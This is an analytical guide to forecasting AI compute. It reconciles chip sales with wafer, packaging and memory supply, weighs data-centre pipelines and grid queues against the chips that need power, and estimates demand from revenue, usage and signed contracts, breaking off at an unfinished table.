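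Nvidia is also making other chips in 2026, so 6.5 million isn't a forecast of its sales. Measuring memory in dollars works only while its price is stable. According to SiliconANGLE, in one quarter of 2026 the memory maker Micron sold only a few per cent more gigabytes of DRAM, the class of memory that includes HBM, while the average price rose by more than 60 per cent. A forecaster who divided that revenue by the old price would have mistaken the price rise for a huge increase in supply.

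Both contracts and machines limit the supply of wafers for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the four big US designers used only about 10 per cent of TSMC's advanced wafer capacity in 2025, far less than their share of CoWoS packaging. Many more wafers could in principle be used for AI chips instead of phones, but phone makers have contracts too, and TSMC's newest lines were already full by mid-2026.

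### Reconciling the two counts

Revenue records a sale, but the factories did the work weeks or months earlier, and some chips go into stock. The two counts should agree once the forecaster adjusts for this:

- chips made = chips sold + increase in finished and unfinished stock

Timing alone can produce a noticeable gap between chip production and sales. If sales grow by 60 per cent a year and a wafer is finished ten weeks before the sale, production runs about 10 per cent ahead of sales. Unsold stock can produce a larger gap. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, apparently intended for China. These chips had used up wafers, memory and packaging but did not appear in any sales figures.

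After these adjustments, the number of chips estimated from revenue should not require more parts than the factories made. When Epoch AI tested this for 2025, the four designers' demand almost never exceeded the supply of packaging in its simulations, and exceeded the supply of memory in about 5 per cent of them. Estimates for single quarters are less reliable, because a small change in the assumed delay moves many chips from one quarter to the next.

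Outside estimates are another check. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and JPMorgan calculated 192,000. For Google's chips, Epoch AI calculated 51,000 and JPMorgan 70,000, though JPMorgan may have included other Broadcom customers. The forecasts for Nvidia therefore deserve more trust than those for other companies.

### The stock of compute and its growth

On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI estimated global AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The figure includes all chips sold since 2022, even those since retired, and data for the last months of 2025 were incomplete. Epoch AI later put the total at about 20 million, of which more than 10 million had been sold in 2025. It thinks the makers it leaves out account for less than a tenth of the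 world's stock.

Growth in sales of AI compute has slowed from its early pace. In January Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months. The earlier rate is higher mostly because it includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

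Small changes in this growth rate make a large difference. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from 10 million H100e in 2025, they reach 25 million in 2026 and about 62 million in 2027. If they only double each year, they reach 20 million and 40 million. By the end of 2027, the total ever sold would be about 107 million in the first case and 80 million in the second. In both cases, most of that compute will have been sold in the previous two years, so any surplus or shortage in 2027 depends mainly on chips made after 2025.

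Forecasts of chip numbers rise much more slowly than forecasts of compute. In June 2026 JPMorgan expected shipments of AI chips to grow from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, increases of 61 per cent and 43 per cent. Compute could still grow 2.5-fold a year, but only if the average chip becomes about 1.55 times as powerful in 2026 and 1.75 times in 2027.

The average computing capacity of the chips sold has jumped before. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, quarterly chip sales rose by 55 per cent, from about 1.75 million to 2.7 million, while the chips' total computing capacity rose more than fourfold, according to the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's table. In the earlier quarter, a typical Google chip was the TPUv5e, with a fifth of the computing capacity of an H100, and Nvidia was selling China the H20, with 15 per cent.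 By the later quarter, Nvidia's best-selling chip was the B300, with 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. Google's chips also became more powerful on average in the third quarter of 2026, when Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent to roughly 800,000 chips but their total capacity doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

A forecaster therefore needs both the chip count and the H100e figure. The number and size of the chips determine how much packaging and memory the factories must supply, while H100e is closer to what customers buy. If Rubin arrives late, JPMorgan's shipment figures could prove right while the supply of compute falls well short of the trend.

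### Chinese production

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, and relies on analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910C and the older 910B. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C. The US Commerce Department's figure for all Ascends was 200,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis's work was the most detailed, and converts this to 530,000 H100e.

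The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have meant only chips made entirely within China. Before the United States tightened its controls, Huawei also obtained processor dies from TSMC and memory from abroad. If that explanation is right, the low figure covers what Chinese factories could make unaided, and most of the chips in the high figure came from a stockpile that Huawei can't easily refill. A forecast that extrapolates from Huawei's 2025 shipments would then be too high.

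A bottom-up estimate has to begin with SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes advanced chips on lines roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre process. SMIC might give Huawei 10,000 wafers a month, with 80 dies on each. Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so these wafers would be enough for 1.9 million chips a year if 40 per cent of the dies work, or just under a million if 20 per cent work. These inputs are illustrative, since outsiders have to infer both the number of wafers and the yield.

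Memory is probably the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before US restrictions on memory took effect. The 910B uses four stacks, according to Epoch AI, and the 910C, which combines two 910B processors, uses eight. If Huawei had received all 7 million stacks, it would have had enough for 875,000 of the 910C, or about fifteen months of production at Epoch AI's figure for 2025. Stacks bought earlier would extend this, but in August 2026 SiliconANGLE still listed high-yield HBM production among China's main gaps.

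Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C in 2026. Doubling Bloomberg's estimate for 2025 gives 600,000 chips, or about 460,000 H100e, which is no more than Epoch AI thinks Huawei made in 2025. Doubling the SemiAnalysis estimate gives 1.3 million chips, or a million H100e. The forecast for 2026 therefore depends as much on which estimate for 2025 is right as on the planned doubling.

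Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is easier to track because its annual report gives unit sales. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, each with about a quarter of the computing power of an H100. Cambricon's reported target for 2026 is 500,000, which would add about 130,000 H100e. Together the two companies might make 0.6 to 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If the world total is 25 million, that is 2 to 5 per cent. Chinese production is too small to determine whether there is a global surplus, but it affects how many foreign chips Chinese companies want.

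### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of total supply have been more accurate than forecasts for particular chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm and news outlet, forecast more than 10 million high-end AI chips for 2025, and JPMorgan later put the number at 10.1 million. DIGITIMES also expected Huawei to overtake AMD, which happened, according to Epoch AI's figures.

The compute forecast published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has also held up so far. It estimated the world's stock at about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected 2.25-fold growth a year, reaching 100 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's table adds up to 9.6 million by March 2025. For the end of 2025, the forecast implied about 18 million, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. For the end of 2026, it implies about 41 million, compared with 45 million if sales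 grow 2.5-fold. The two sources may convert chips to H100e slightly differently, and the hardest part of the forecast, growth in 2027, is still untested.

JPMorgan's forecasts for individual generations of Nvidia chips were much further off. TweakTown's *NVIDIA expected to ship 5.2M Blackwell GPUs in 2025, 1.8M in 2026* (2025) reports that the bank expected Nvidia to ship 5.2 million Blackwells in 2025, then 1.8 million more and 5.7 million Rubin chips in 2026. Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwells by October 2025, including some from late 2024. To reach the 2025 forecast, it would have needed to sell well over 2 million more in two months, but Epoch AI counts only about 890,000 for the whole third quarter. Part of the gap may be because the forecast counted chips when they left the factory rather than when they were sold. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia used 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, which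 would have been enough for about 5.4 million Blackwells, although some went into Hoppers.

Rubin arrived later than the bank had assumed. Nvidia recorded no revenue from it before August 2026, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the following quarter, which is 400,000 chips at an assumed $50,000 each. Nvidia made up for the delay by selling more Blackwells, so the bank's forecast for total chips was off by less than its forecast for either generation.

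The bank's TPU forecast looks too high as well. In January 2026 it raised its estimate to 3.7 million for 2026 and 5 million for 2027, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for the first three quarters come to about 1.7 million, and the calculation from Broadcom's guidance adds roughly 0.9 million for the fourth, for a total of about 2.6 million. However, that total excludes any TPUs that Google gets through other suppliers.

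Companies can miss their own sales targets for lack of buyers. Epoch AI notes that Intel suggested in late 2024 that it would sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of that year. A forecast of factory output would have missed this, because the chips had been made but too few customers wanted them. By contrast, Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year matches Epoch AI's estimate of deliveries, which was revised after Amazon's disclosure.

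Forecast errors for individual chips partly cancel because the chips compete for the same packaging and memory. When one model is delayed, another can use its share. It makes sense to forecast the total from those shared limits first, then divide it between companies and models.

### Which expansions can still affect 2027

New capacity has to be ready months before the chips are sold. Making and packaging a chip takes four to six months, so the wafer for a chip sold in December 2027 has to be started between June and August. New machines need to be working by the middle of 2027 to affect that year's sales at all, and by early 2027 to affect them much. A factory whose construction begins in December 2026 will be too late to add to 2027 sales.

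Packaging is unlikely to prevent JPMorgan's forecast of 23.3 million chips from coming true, because capacity can still expand in time. Deep News reports that the bank expected CoWoS capacity to reach 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and raised its estimate for 2027 by 13 per cent because TSMC was adding lines throughout that year. At 16 finished chips per wafer, 23.3 million chips would need an average of 121,000 wafers a month, only 5 per cent more than the capacity forecast for the end of 2026.

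Memory production would need a larger increase. If the average chip in 2027 carries 200 gigabytes, 23.3 million chips need about 4.7 billion gigabytes. At $15 a gigabyte, sales in the last quarter of 2025 correspond to about 3 billion gigabytes a year, so production would have to rise by more than half. Memory makers can get some of this increase within the year by converting existing lines to HBM. Micron's nearly flat DRAM volumes are compatible with such conversion, because a converted line produces fewer gigabytes in total. But ordinary memory is already scarce and expensive, so makers now give up profitable sales each time they convert a line.

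TSMC can make more AI processor dies by installing machines in finished cleanrooms, giving AI companies wafers that phone makers had reserved, or improving its yields. In the B300 example, raising the share of good dies from two-thirds to three-quarters would add as many good dies as 50,000 extra wafers. Building new cleanrooms takes longer, and SemiAnalysis expected TSMC's shortage to last until about March 2028.

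Intel is unlikely to relieve that shortage in 2027. Most of its factory output is still for its own products, and as of August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, no named outside customer had committed to large volumes on 14A, Intel's coming process. A customer that signed at the end of 2026 would still have to design a chip for Intel's process, test it and increase production, so any large supply would come in 2028 or later.

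The forecast for 2027 is more likely to be too high than too low, because a delay in any one of dies, packaging or memory would reduce output, while a large increase would need more of all three. A surplus in 2027 would more likely come from weak demand or a lack of powered buildings to house the chips than from unexpectedly high chip production.

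## Forecast how many chips can be installed and powered

Many announced data centres open late or never. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts 300 gigawatts (GW) of US capacity announced for 2027 to 2030, but the research firm expects developers to add only 121 GW in those years. A forecaster estimating how many AI chips can run by a given date has to reduce announced capacity in a similar way and then work out how much power the chips need.

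### From announcements to working capacity

A developer usually announces a data centre, gets permits, raises money and orders equipment, builds, and then connects the site to power, though not always in that order. The further a project has got, the likelier it is to open on time. After removing duplicates, the forecaster adds up the remaining projects:

- expected capacity by a date = sum of (capacity × chance of completion × chance that a completed project opens by that date)

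Besides double announcements by landlord and tenant, duplicates arise when a developer applies for connections in several places but intends to build in only one. Matching addresses, subsidiaries and customers will catch many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country's developers list 120 GW for completion by the end of 2027, and 20 GW of that is duplicates. In December 2026 the other 100 GW might look like this:

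| Stage reached | GW listed | Chance of completion | Chance of opening by end of 2027, if completed | Expected GW by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 50 | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Permitted | 15 | 40% | 10% | 0.6 |
| Financed, equipment ordered | 10 | 70% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Under construction | 20 | 95% | 70% | 13.3 |
| Connected | 5 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **21.0** |

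In this example, developers eventually build 42 of the 100 GW, but only half of that opens by the deadline. If the duplicates were spread evenly across the stages, leaving them in would have added about 4 GW to the forecast.

These probabilities are invented, but published forecasts offer some guidance. For 2027 and 2028, Rystad's totals imply that developers will complete about 72 of the 109 GW they have planned. They had already started roughly half of the 109 GW, so to reach 72 GW they must finish all of that half and about a third of the rest. For 2029 and 2030, Rystad expects them to complete only a quarter of the planned capacity. E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that EPRI, a research institute for the US power industry, similarly assumed in its lowest scenario that developers would finish most projects under construction and a quarter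 of those in advanced planning by 2030.

Even projects that do open are often delayed. Rystad expects slow construction to push nearly a third of 2027–28 capacity past the planned year. In 2025, 26 per cent of 110 planned projects ran late and developers quietly changed the dates of another 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026).

New developers tend to be the most optimistic about schedules. In the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe a New Jersey site for the neocloud Nebius. Its developer promised the first 50 megawatts (MW) in four months, but late equipment and slow installation stretched this to ten or eleven, which was still fast for the industry. Knuhtsen et al. treat a project as past its riskiest phase once the developer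 has secured at least two of land, a source of power and permits.

Adding up the projects gives a reasonable average but doesn't show how wrong the total could be, because many projects can be delayed for the same reason. For example, Texas stopped issuing certain environmental permits to data centres in September 2026 and resumed in November. Its governor-elect has promised a new pause from January. Rystad thinks the new pause would delay about 3 GW if it lasted until September 2027, and over 10 GW if it lasted another year.

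### Grid queues and phantom applications

Grid queues contain many projects that nobody will build. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator, reports that the queue there grew from 41 to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. Some 315 data-centre projects account for about 73 GW of the total, while Britain's peak demand is 45 GW. Building them all would cost an estimated £693 billion, more than the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

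The queue of large electricity users in Texas grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By the summer of 2026 ERCOT (2026), the state's grid operator, was tracking about 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak. Data centres accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the total. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged in June that 311 GW of the Texas queue was phantom demand from data centres.

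A completion rate calculated by comparing the sites already running with the whole queue would be too low, because most applicants joined too recently to have built anything. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation, shows 3.9 GW operating against 439 GW in the queue, or 0.9 per cent. Using an older queue is still rough, but it gives projects some time to progress. The 9 GW that ERCOT had approved to draw power by March 2026 equals 14 per cent of the queue at the end of 2024.

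It is rational for developers to apply for more grid connections than they need when a place in the queue costs little and land with a connection sells for much more than land without one. A signed connection offer lets the developer build but does not require it to. Suppose a place for a 100 MW project costs £1 million, and the developer has a 5 per cent chance of selling the connected site for a £40 million profit. The expected profit is £2 million, twice the cost, so the developer has reason to apply at several sites. Ofgem also found that developers hold several projects in case one fails to get land, planning permission or a connection.

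Ofgem's proposed remedy is a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per MW for projects of 40 MW or more. Developers would get it back when the site received power and lose it if they abandoned the project. At the lowest rate, the 100 MW speculator would put up £23.8 million and, with a 95 per cent chance of failure, expect to lose £22.6 million. A developer with a 95 per cent chance of success would expect to lose £1.2 million, plus the cost of tying up the money. Ofgem calculates that the deposit would reduce the yearly return on a hypothetical project connecting in 2029 from 14.7 per cent to between 14.2 and 14.5 per cent. For a 2035 connection, the highest deposit would reduce the return to 13 per cent. Developers would also have to show at set milestones that they had a credible customer, the necessary finance and orders for equipment with long delivery times.

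Small fees probably do much less. Texas began requiring a study fee of at least $100,000 and proof that the developer controls the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues say speculative filings slowed, but the queue still grew by about 60 GW between April and the summer of 2026. In Ohio, requests to one utility fell from over 30 GW to 13 GW after the state regulator issued an order on data centres in July 2025, according to S&P Global (2025). Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per MW for contracts signed from January 2027, Rystad reports. When a queue shrinks after rules like these take effect, not all of the fall is lost demand, because many of the projects were never going to open.

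Texas is now sorting its queue through a process called Batch Zero. Developers had to submit technical studies by July 2026. ERCOT divides the requests into those that keep capacity it has already allocated, those that need further study and those it excludes (ERCOT, 2026). Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, told state legislators that each project would receive a power allocation for each year from 2028 to 2032 (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). For projects that depend on the grid, those allocations will be a much better upper limit than the queue.

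### What trackers can see

Satellite images show whether a building exists. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses monthly images of US sites and counts construction as started when foundations and steel appear, not when land is cleared. In November 2026 Cleanview counted 58 GW under construction and 65 GW operating. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) gives 70 GW under construction and another 276 GW planned.

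Images can also show how much of a building is ready. SemiAnalysis counted the cooling units on the roof of the Nebius site in December 2025 and estimated that 25 MW was running, against a target of 100 MW for the year. But images can't show whether a customer has signed a contract. Permits can add the planned capacity and power source, and Epoch AI combines them with satellite images to track the largest AI sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, those sites hold only a minority of the world's AI compute, so their total is far too low for a global forecast.

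SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities and also uses property records, electricity use and freedom-of-information requests. Its wider coverage makes it better suited to estimating a total. However, SemiAnalysis sells the model, and outsiders can't check most of the site list or the assumptions about delays.

Company guidance covers plans that satellite images can't show, but companies have reasons to sound optimistic. In August 2026 Elon Musk said that SpaceX aimed to add 6 to 8 GW in 2027, and possibly over 10 (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*). Oracle told investors that its New Mexico campus would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects 2029 because the campus depends on a gas pipeline that regulators have not approved.

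Construction starts allow an independent forecast for 2027. If a data centre takes 18 months to build, those opening in 2027 began construction between July 2025 and June 2026, when Cleanview's figures imply about 33 GW of US starts. If building takes two years, the relevant starts are those of 2025, which total just over 20 GW. A few large buildings can distort the quarterly trend. Starts fell by 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but three buildings accounted for over a third of the capacity started in October. If work on them had begun a month earlier, starts would have fallen by 14 per cent.

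### Were half of 2026's data centres late?

Sightline Climate (2026) estimated in early 2026 that 30 to 50 per cent of the data-centre capacity due worldwide that year was unlikely to open by the end of it. It had counted 16 GW due across about 140 projects, of which 5 GW was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. News reports, including those by Sims and TechSpot (2026), turned this into a claim that the same share of US data centres would be delayed or cancelled.

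Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that, over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1 per cent for sites that North American hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5 per cent for sites that they and others rent. They also said that satellite images showed more than 5 GW under construction at just two hyperscalers.

Other data support SemiAnalysis on the amount of construction. Cleanview's figures imply that US developers started about 13 GW between April and October 2025, and few of those buildings could have been finished by the time Sightline published its count. Some were due in 2027, but a count of 5 GW for the whole world still looks much too low. Chip sales also suggest that Sightline counts too little. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity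 in 2025. The 10 million H100e that Epoch AI counted in that year's sales would need about 13 GW, including overheads. Some of those chips replaced older ones or were still in transit, but probably fewer than half.

Sightline's list covers sites above 50 MW announced since 2024, so it misses older projects, which have had more time to reach construction, and includes many new ones with unrealistic dates. Sightline's estimate may be about right for that list, given that over a third of the projects due in 2025 were delayed. SemiAnalysis had never expected most of the doubtful projects to open in 2026, so their delay did not change its forecast.

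But a stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. SemiAnalysis compared its June forecast with its own earlier one, and the forecast still has to be tested against the capacity that had opened by the end of December. Until then, the evidence does not support the claim that half of US capacity for 2026 was late, and a forecaster should not apply a 50 per cent discount to a list that already excludes speculative projects.

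### Do the chips fit the sites?

The power that a year's chips need is:

- power needed = number of chips × average power per chip × 2

The 23.3 million chips that JPMorgan expects in 2027 would need 47 GW, assuming that each chip draws 1 kilowatt and that servers, networking, cooling and other overheads double the total.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the average chip sold in 2025 had roughly the computing capacity of one H100 and drew only about 0.67 kilowatts. At that average, the 2027 chips would need 31 GW. Newer chips draw more. Nvidia rates its B300 at 1.4 kilowatts, and if every chip drew that much, the total would be 65 GW. One kilowatt is a reasonable middle estimate for a mix of Nvidia's chips and others that draw less power.

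If installation takes three months, the chips that need power in 2027 are those sold from October 2026 to September 2027. With sales growing by 43 per cent a year, that is about 21.3 million chips, or 43 GW at 1 kilowatt each.

Estimates of new capacity in 2027 differ by a factor of two. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in October that the world would add more than 50 GW that year. They criticise the investor Brad Gerstner for guessing about 25 GW, and point to 40 campuses in advanced construction that should deliver over 24 GW alone. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), SemiAnalysis puts 33.8 GW of the 2027 total in its top 20 US states and says builders have started about three-quarters of it. The 33 GW implied by Cleanview's data on construction starts is close to this figure if construction takes 18 months.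 Gerstner would probably be right only if construction took two years or more.

Ordinary computing will use some of the new capacity. If AI chips get 85 per cent of it, the sites opening in 2027 can take this many chips, in millions:

| Average power per chip | 25 GW of new sites | 50 GW of new sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 kW | 15.9 | 31.7 |
| 1.0 kW | 10.6 | 21.3 |
| 1.4 kW | 7.6 | 15.2 |

If each chip uses 1 kilowatt, the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts would be almost exactly enough for the 21.3 million chips. If Gerstner's guess is right, there would be capacity for only half of them. Buyers would then store chips, as Amazon did in 2026, or postpone orders.

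Owners could also make room by removing old servers or running chips below their rated maximum. Rystad's gigawatts cover the whole facility, while some trackers count only the power for computing equipment. If the 50 GW excluded cooling and other building loads, the multiplier would fall from 2 to about 1.5, and the same sites could take around 28 million chips.

### Too many chips now, too many data centres in 2028?

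On 22 October 2026 the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported that SemiAnalysis already saw a mild surplus of GPUs (*SemiAnalysis：现在GPU过剩 2028年数据中心就过剩了*, 2026). According to the report, the firm thought GPUs were easier to get than the power to run them, but that this could reverse in 2028 and leave too many data centres. The report is a short second-hand summary, but it fits the article that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues had published three days earlier. They asked whether the world would face a data-centre oversupply, and wrote that memory and processor dies might become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028.

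The "surplus" of GPUs in this report seems to mean that there were more chips than powered places to put them, not that buyers had lost interest. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in an interview that autumn that demand for compute still exceeded supply (Kantrowitz, *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*). In late October, IBTimes UK cited figures showing a 45 per cent rise in H100 rents since December, which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya blamed on scarce electricity. BloombergNEF had also concluded in the summer that chip production was more than sufficient (Latitude Media, *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*).

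A surplus of data centres in 2028 is harder to establish. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that in November SemiAnalysis expected the total silicon area of AI chips to grow by 80 per cent in 2028. If the chips' power needs grew at the same rate from 47 GW, they would reach 84 GW. A three-month installation lag would reduce the power needed that year to about 73 GW. Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 GW of new US capacity in 2028. If the United States again accounted for about two-thirds of the world's new capacity, and AI chips used 85 per cent of the worldwide total, about 78 GW would be available for them. That would leave 5 GW of powered sites without chips, far less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

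By mid-November, SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of 2028 spending on AI chips by 28 per cent, eleven days after its previous update. It cited slower revenue growth at AI developers, more cautious investors and, less importantly, delays to 5.8 GW of US capacity after the midterm elections. Projects without a hyperscaler as a customer had the most trouble raising money. Weaker chip orders would make a data-centre surplus more likely, while fewer sites would have the opposite effect. SemiAnalysis also expected power per chip to rise more slowly than before, so the same number of chips would need fewer sites.

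Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, questioned whether the outlook could have worsened so much so quickly, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. A forecast for 2027 can rely mainly on buildings already visible in satellite images. Developers had not started building most of the US capacity due in 2028 by November 2026, so a forecast for that year should have a much wider range until we know how much construction they start in the first half of 2027.

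## Forecast how much compute buyers will pay for

SemiAnalysis cut its 2028 forecast partly because AI developers' revenue was growing more slowly. A forecaster can estimate demand from that revenue, from the compute developers use, or from the contracts they have signed. Each method misses something different, so trying all three is worthwhile.

### Start from revenue

AI services eventually have to earn enough to pay for the equipment they run on. For one year's investment:

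- AI sales needed per year = (yearly capital charge + yearly running costs) ÷ share of sales spent on compute

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Microsoft spends about two-thirds of its capital budget on processors, according to Tunguz (2026). If the other three companies spend the same share, chips last five years, buildings last 20, and interest is 10 per cent, the capital charge is about $140 billion a year. Annual running costs of 5 per cent of the investment, as in the earlier H100 example, bring the total to about $172 billion a year.

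Customers have to spend more than that, because AI developers also pay staff, sales partners and other suppliers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its $16.29 billion revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that share, repaying the 2026 investment would take about $313 billion of AI sales a year for five years. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which is an annual rate of $67 billion. Repaying the 2026 investment would take almost five companies with that revenue, and repaying the 2027 investment would take more.

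The result depends heavily on chip life and developers' margins. If chips last three years instead of five, the sales needed rise to about $420 billion. If chips last five years but developers spend only 40 per cent of their revenue on compute, the figure is $430 billion. The investor Michael Burry claims that cloud companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (2026), which would mean that their chips lose value faster than their accounts show. Evidence from 2026 so far contradicts him. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), but they renewed during a shortage, when even old chips are valuable.

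Contract prices give a rough check on whether buyers are covering the full cost. Digital Citizen reports that 6 to 8 GW of capacity might cost $300 to $400 billion, or $50 billion per GW. On the assumptions above, the full cost of a gigawatt is about $13 billion a year. Nebius has cited multi-year contracts worth $20 to $25 million per megawatt a year, which is $20 to $25 billion per GW. If both figures use the same measure of capacity, these customers agreed to pay at least 50% more than the full cost.

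The $650 billion includes equipment for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, whose income does not count as AI sales. It leaves out the neoclouds, Oracle and every Chinese company. More importantly, the method calculates how much customers need to spend and does not forecast how much they will spend.

### Start from use

AI developers measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Running a trained model for users is called inference. The compute a developer needs, in H100e, is:

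- tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (peak operations per second of an H100 × utilisation) + compute for research and training

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and needs two operations per parameter. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 10 per cent utilisation it serves 1,000 tokens a second, so a million H100e serve about 86 trillion tokens a day. A model that used a tenth as many parameters per token would need a tenth as many chips for the same traffic, so estimating chip demand from a token count requires knowing the model's size.

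Epoch AI estimates total use another way, mainly from the power capacity that developers disclose, their financial filings and its own analysis of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100e:

| Developer | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
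| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30 per cent of the roughly 20 million ever sold by then. The rest includes chips that Google and Meta used for other products, chips that cloud companies rented to everyone else, Chinese companies' chips, and chips that owners had retired or not yet installed.

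OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If all five developers tripled their compute during 2026, they would take another 12 million H100e, about half of the 25 million that the supply trend implies for the year. Other buyers would have to take the rest.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for 2027 leave even more capacity for other buyers. According to Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, OpenAI said in a memo earlier in 2026 that it planned to grow from 1.9 GW in 2025 to 30 GW by 2030, and that Anthropic planned to grow from 1.4 GW to 7 or 8 GW by the end of 2027. If both grow at a steady rate, they will add about 7 GW in total in 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 GW. The Anthropic figure comes from a rival and may be out of date, because Anthropic has since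 signed large contracts. Even if the two companies add twice as much, most of the new capacity will need other customers.

How much developers will pay for compute also depends on what they use it for. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, including training. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. No customer pays directly for the rest, so demand for it depends on what managers think research is worth and what investors will fund.

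Deloitte predicted in 2025 that inference would take two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, and that demand would grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The growth rate is weak evidence about the whole market, because Deloitte took it from a study of the power needed to train the largest models.

In a shortage, developers use whatever compute they can get, so their usage mostly measures supply. It doesn't show how much more they would have bought, or what they would pay once compute is plentiful.

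### Start from signed contracts

Contracts state a price as well as a quantity. In February 2026, the backlog of signed but undelivered business at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle exceeded $1.6 trillion, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). A few months later it had reached $2.09 trillion, according to Evans, the founder of the news site Cloud Wars. These totals cover many years and include ordinary cloud services. To turn a contract into a demand forecast:

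- expected yearly payment = yearly amount × chance that the buyer keeps the contract × share of the bill that it can pay

Anthropic's prospectus makes it possible to try this. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. Spreading each deal over its term gives this breakdown:

| Supplier | Total | Average per year | Can Anthropic cancel? |
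|---|---|---|---|
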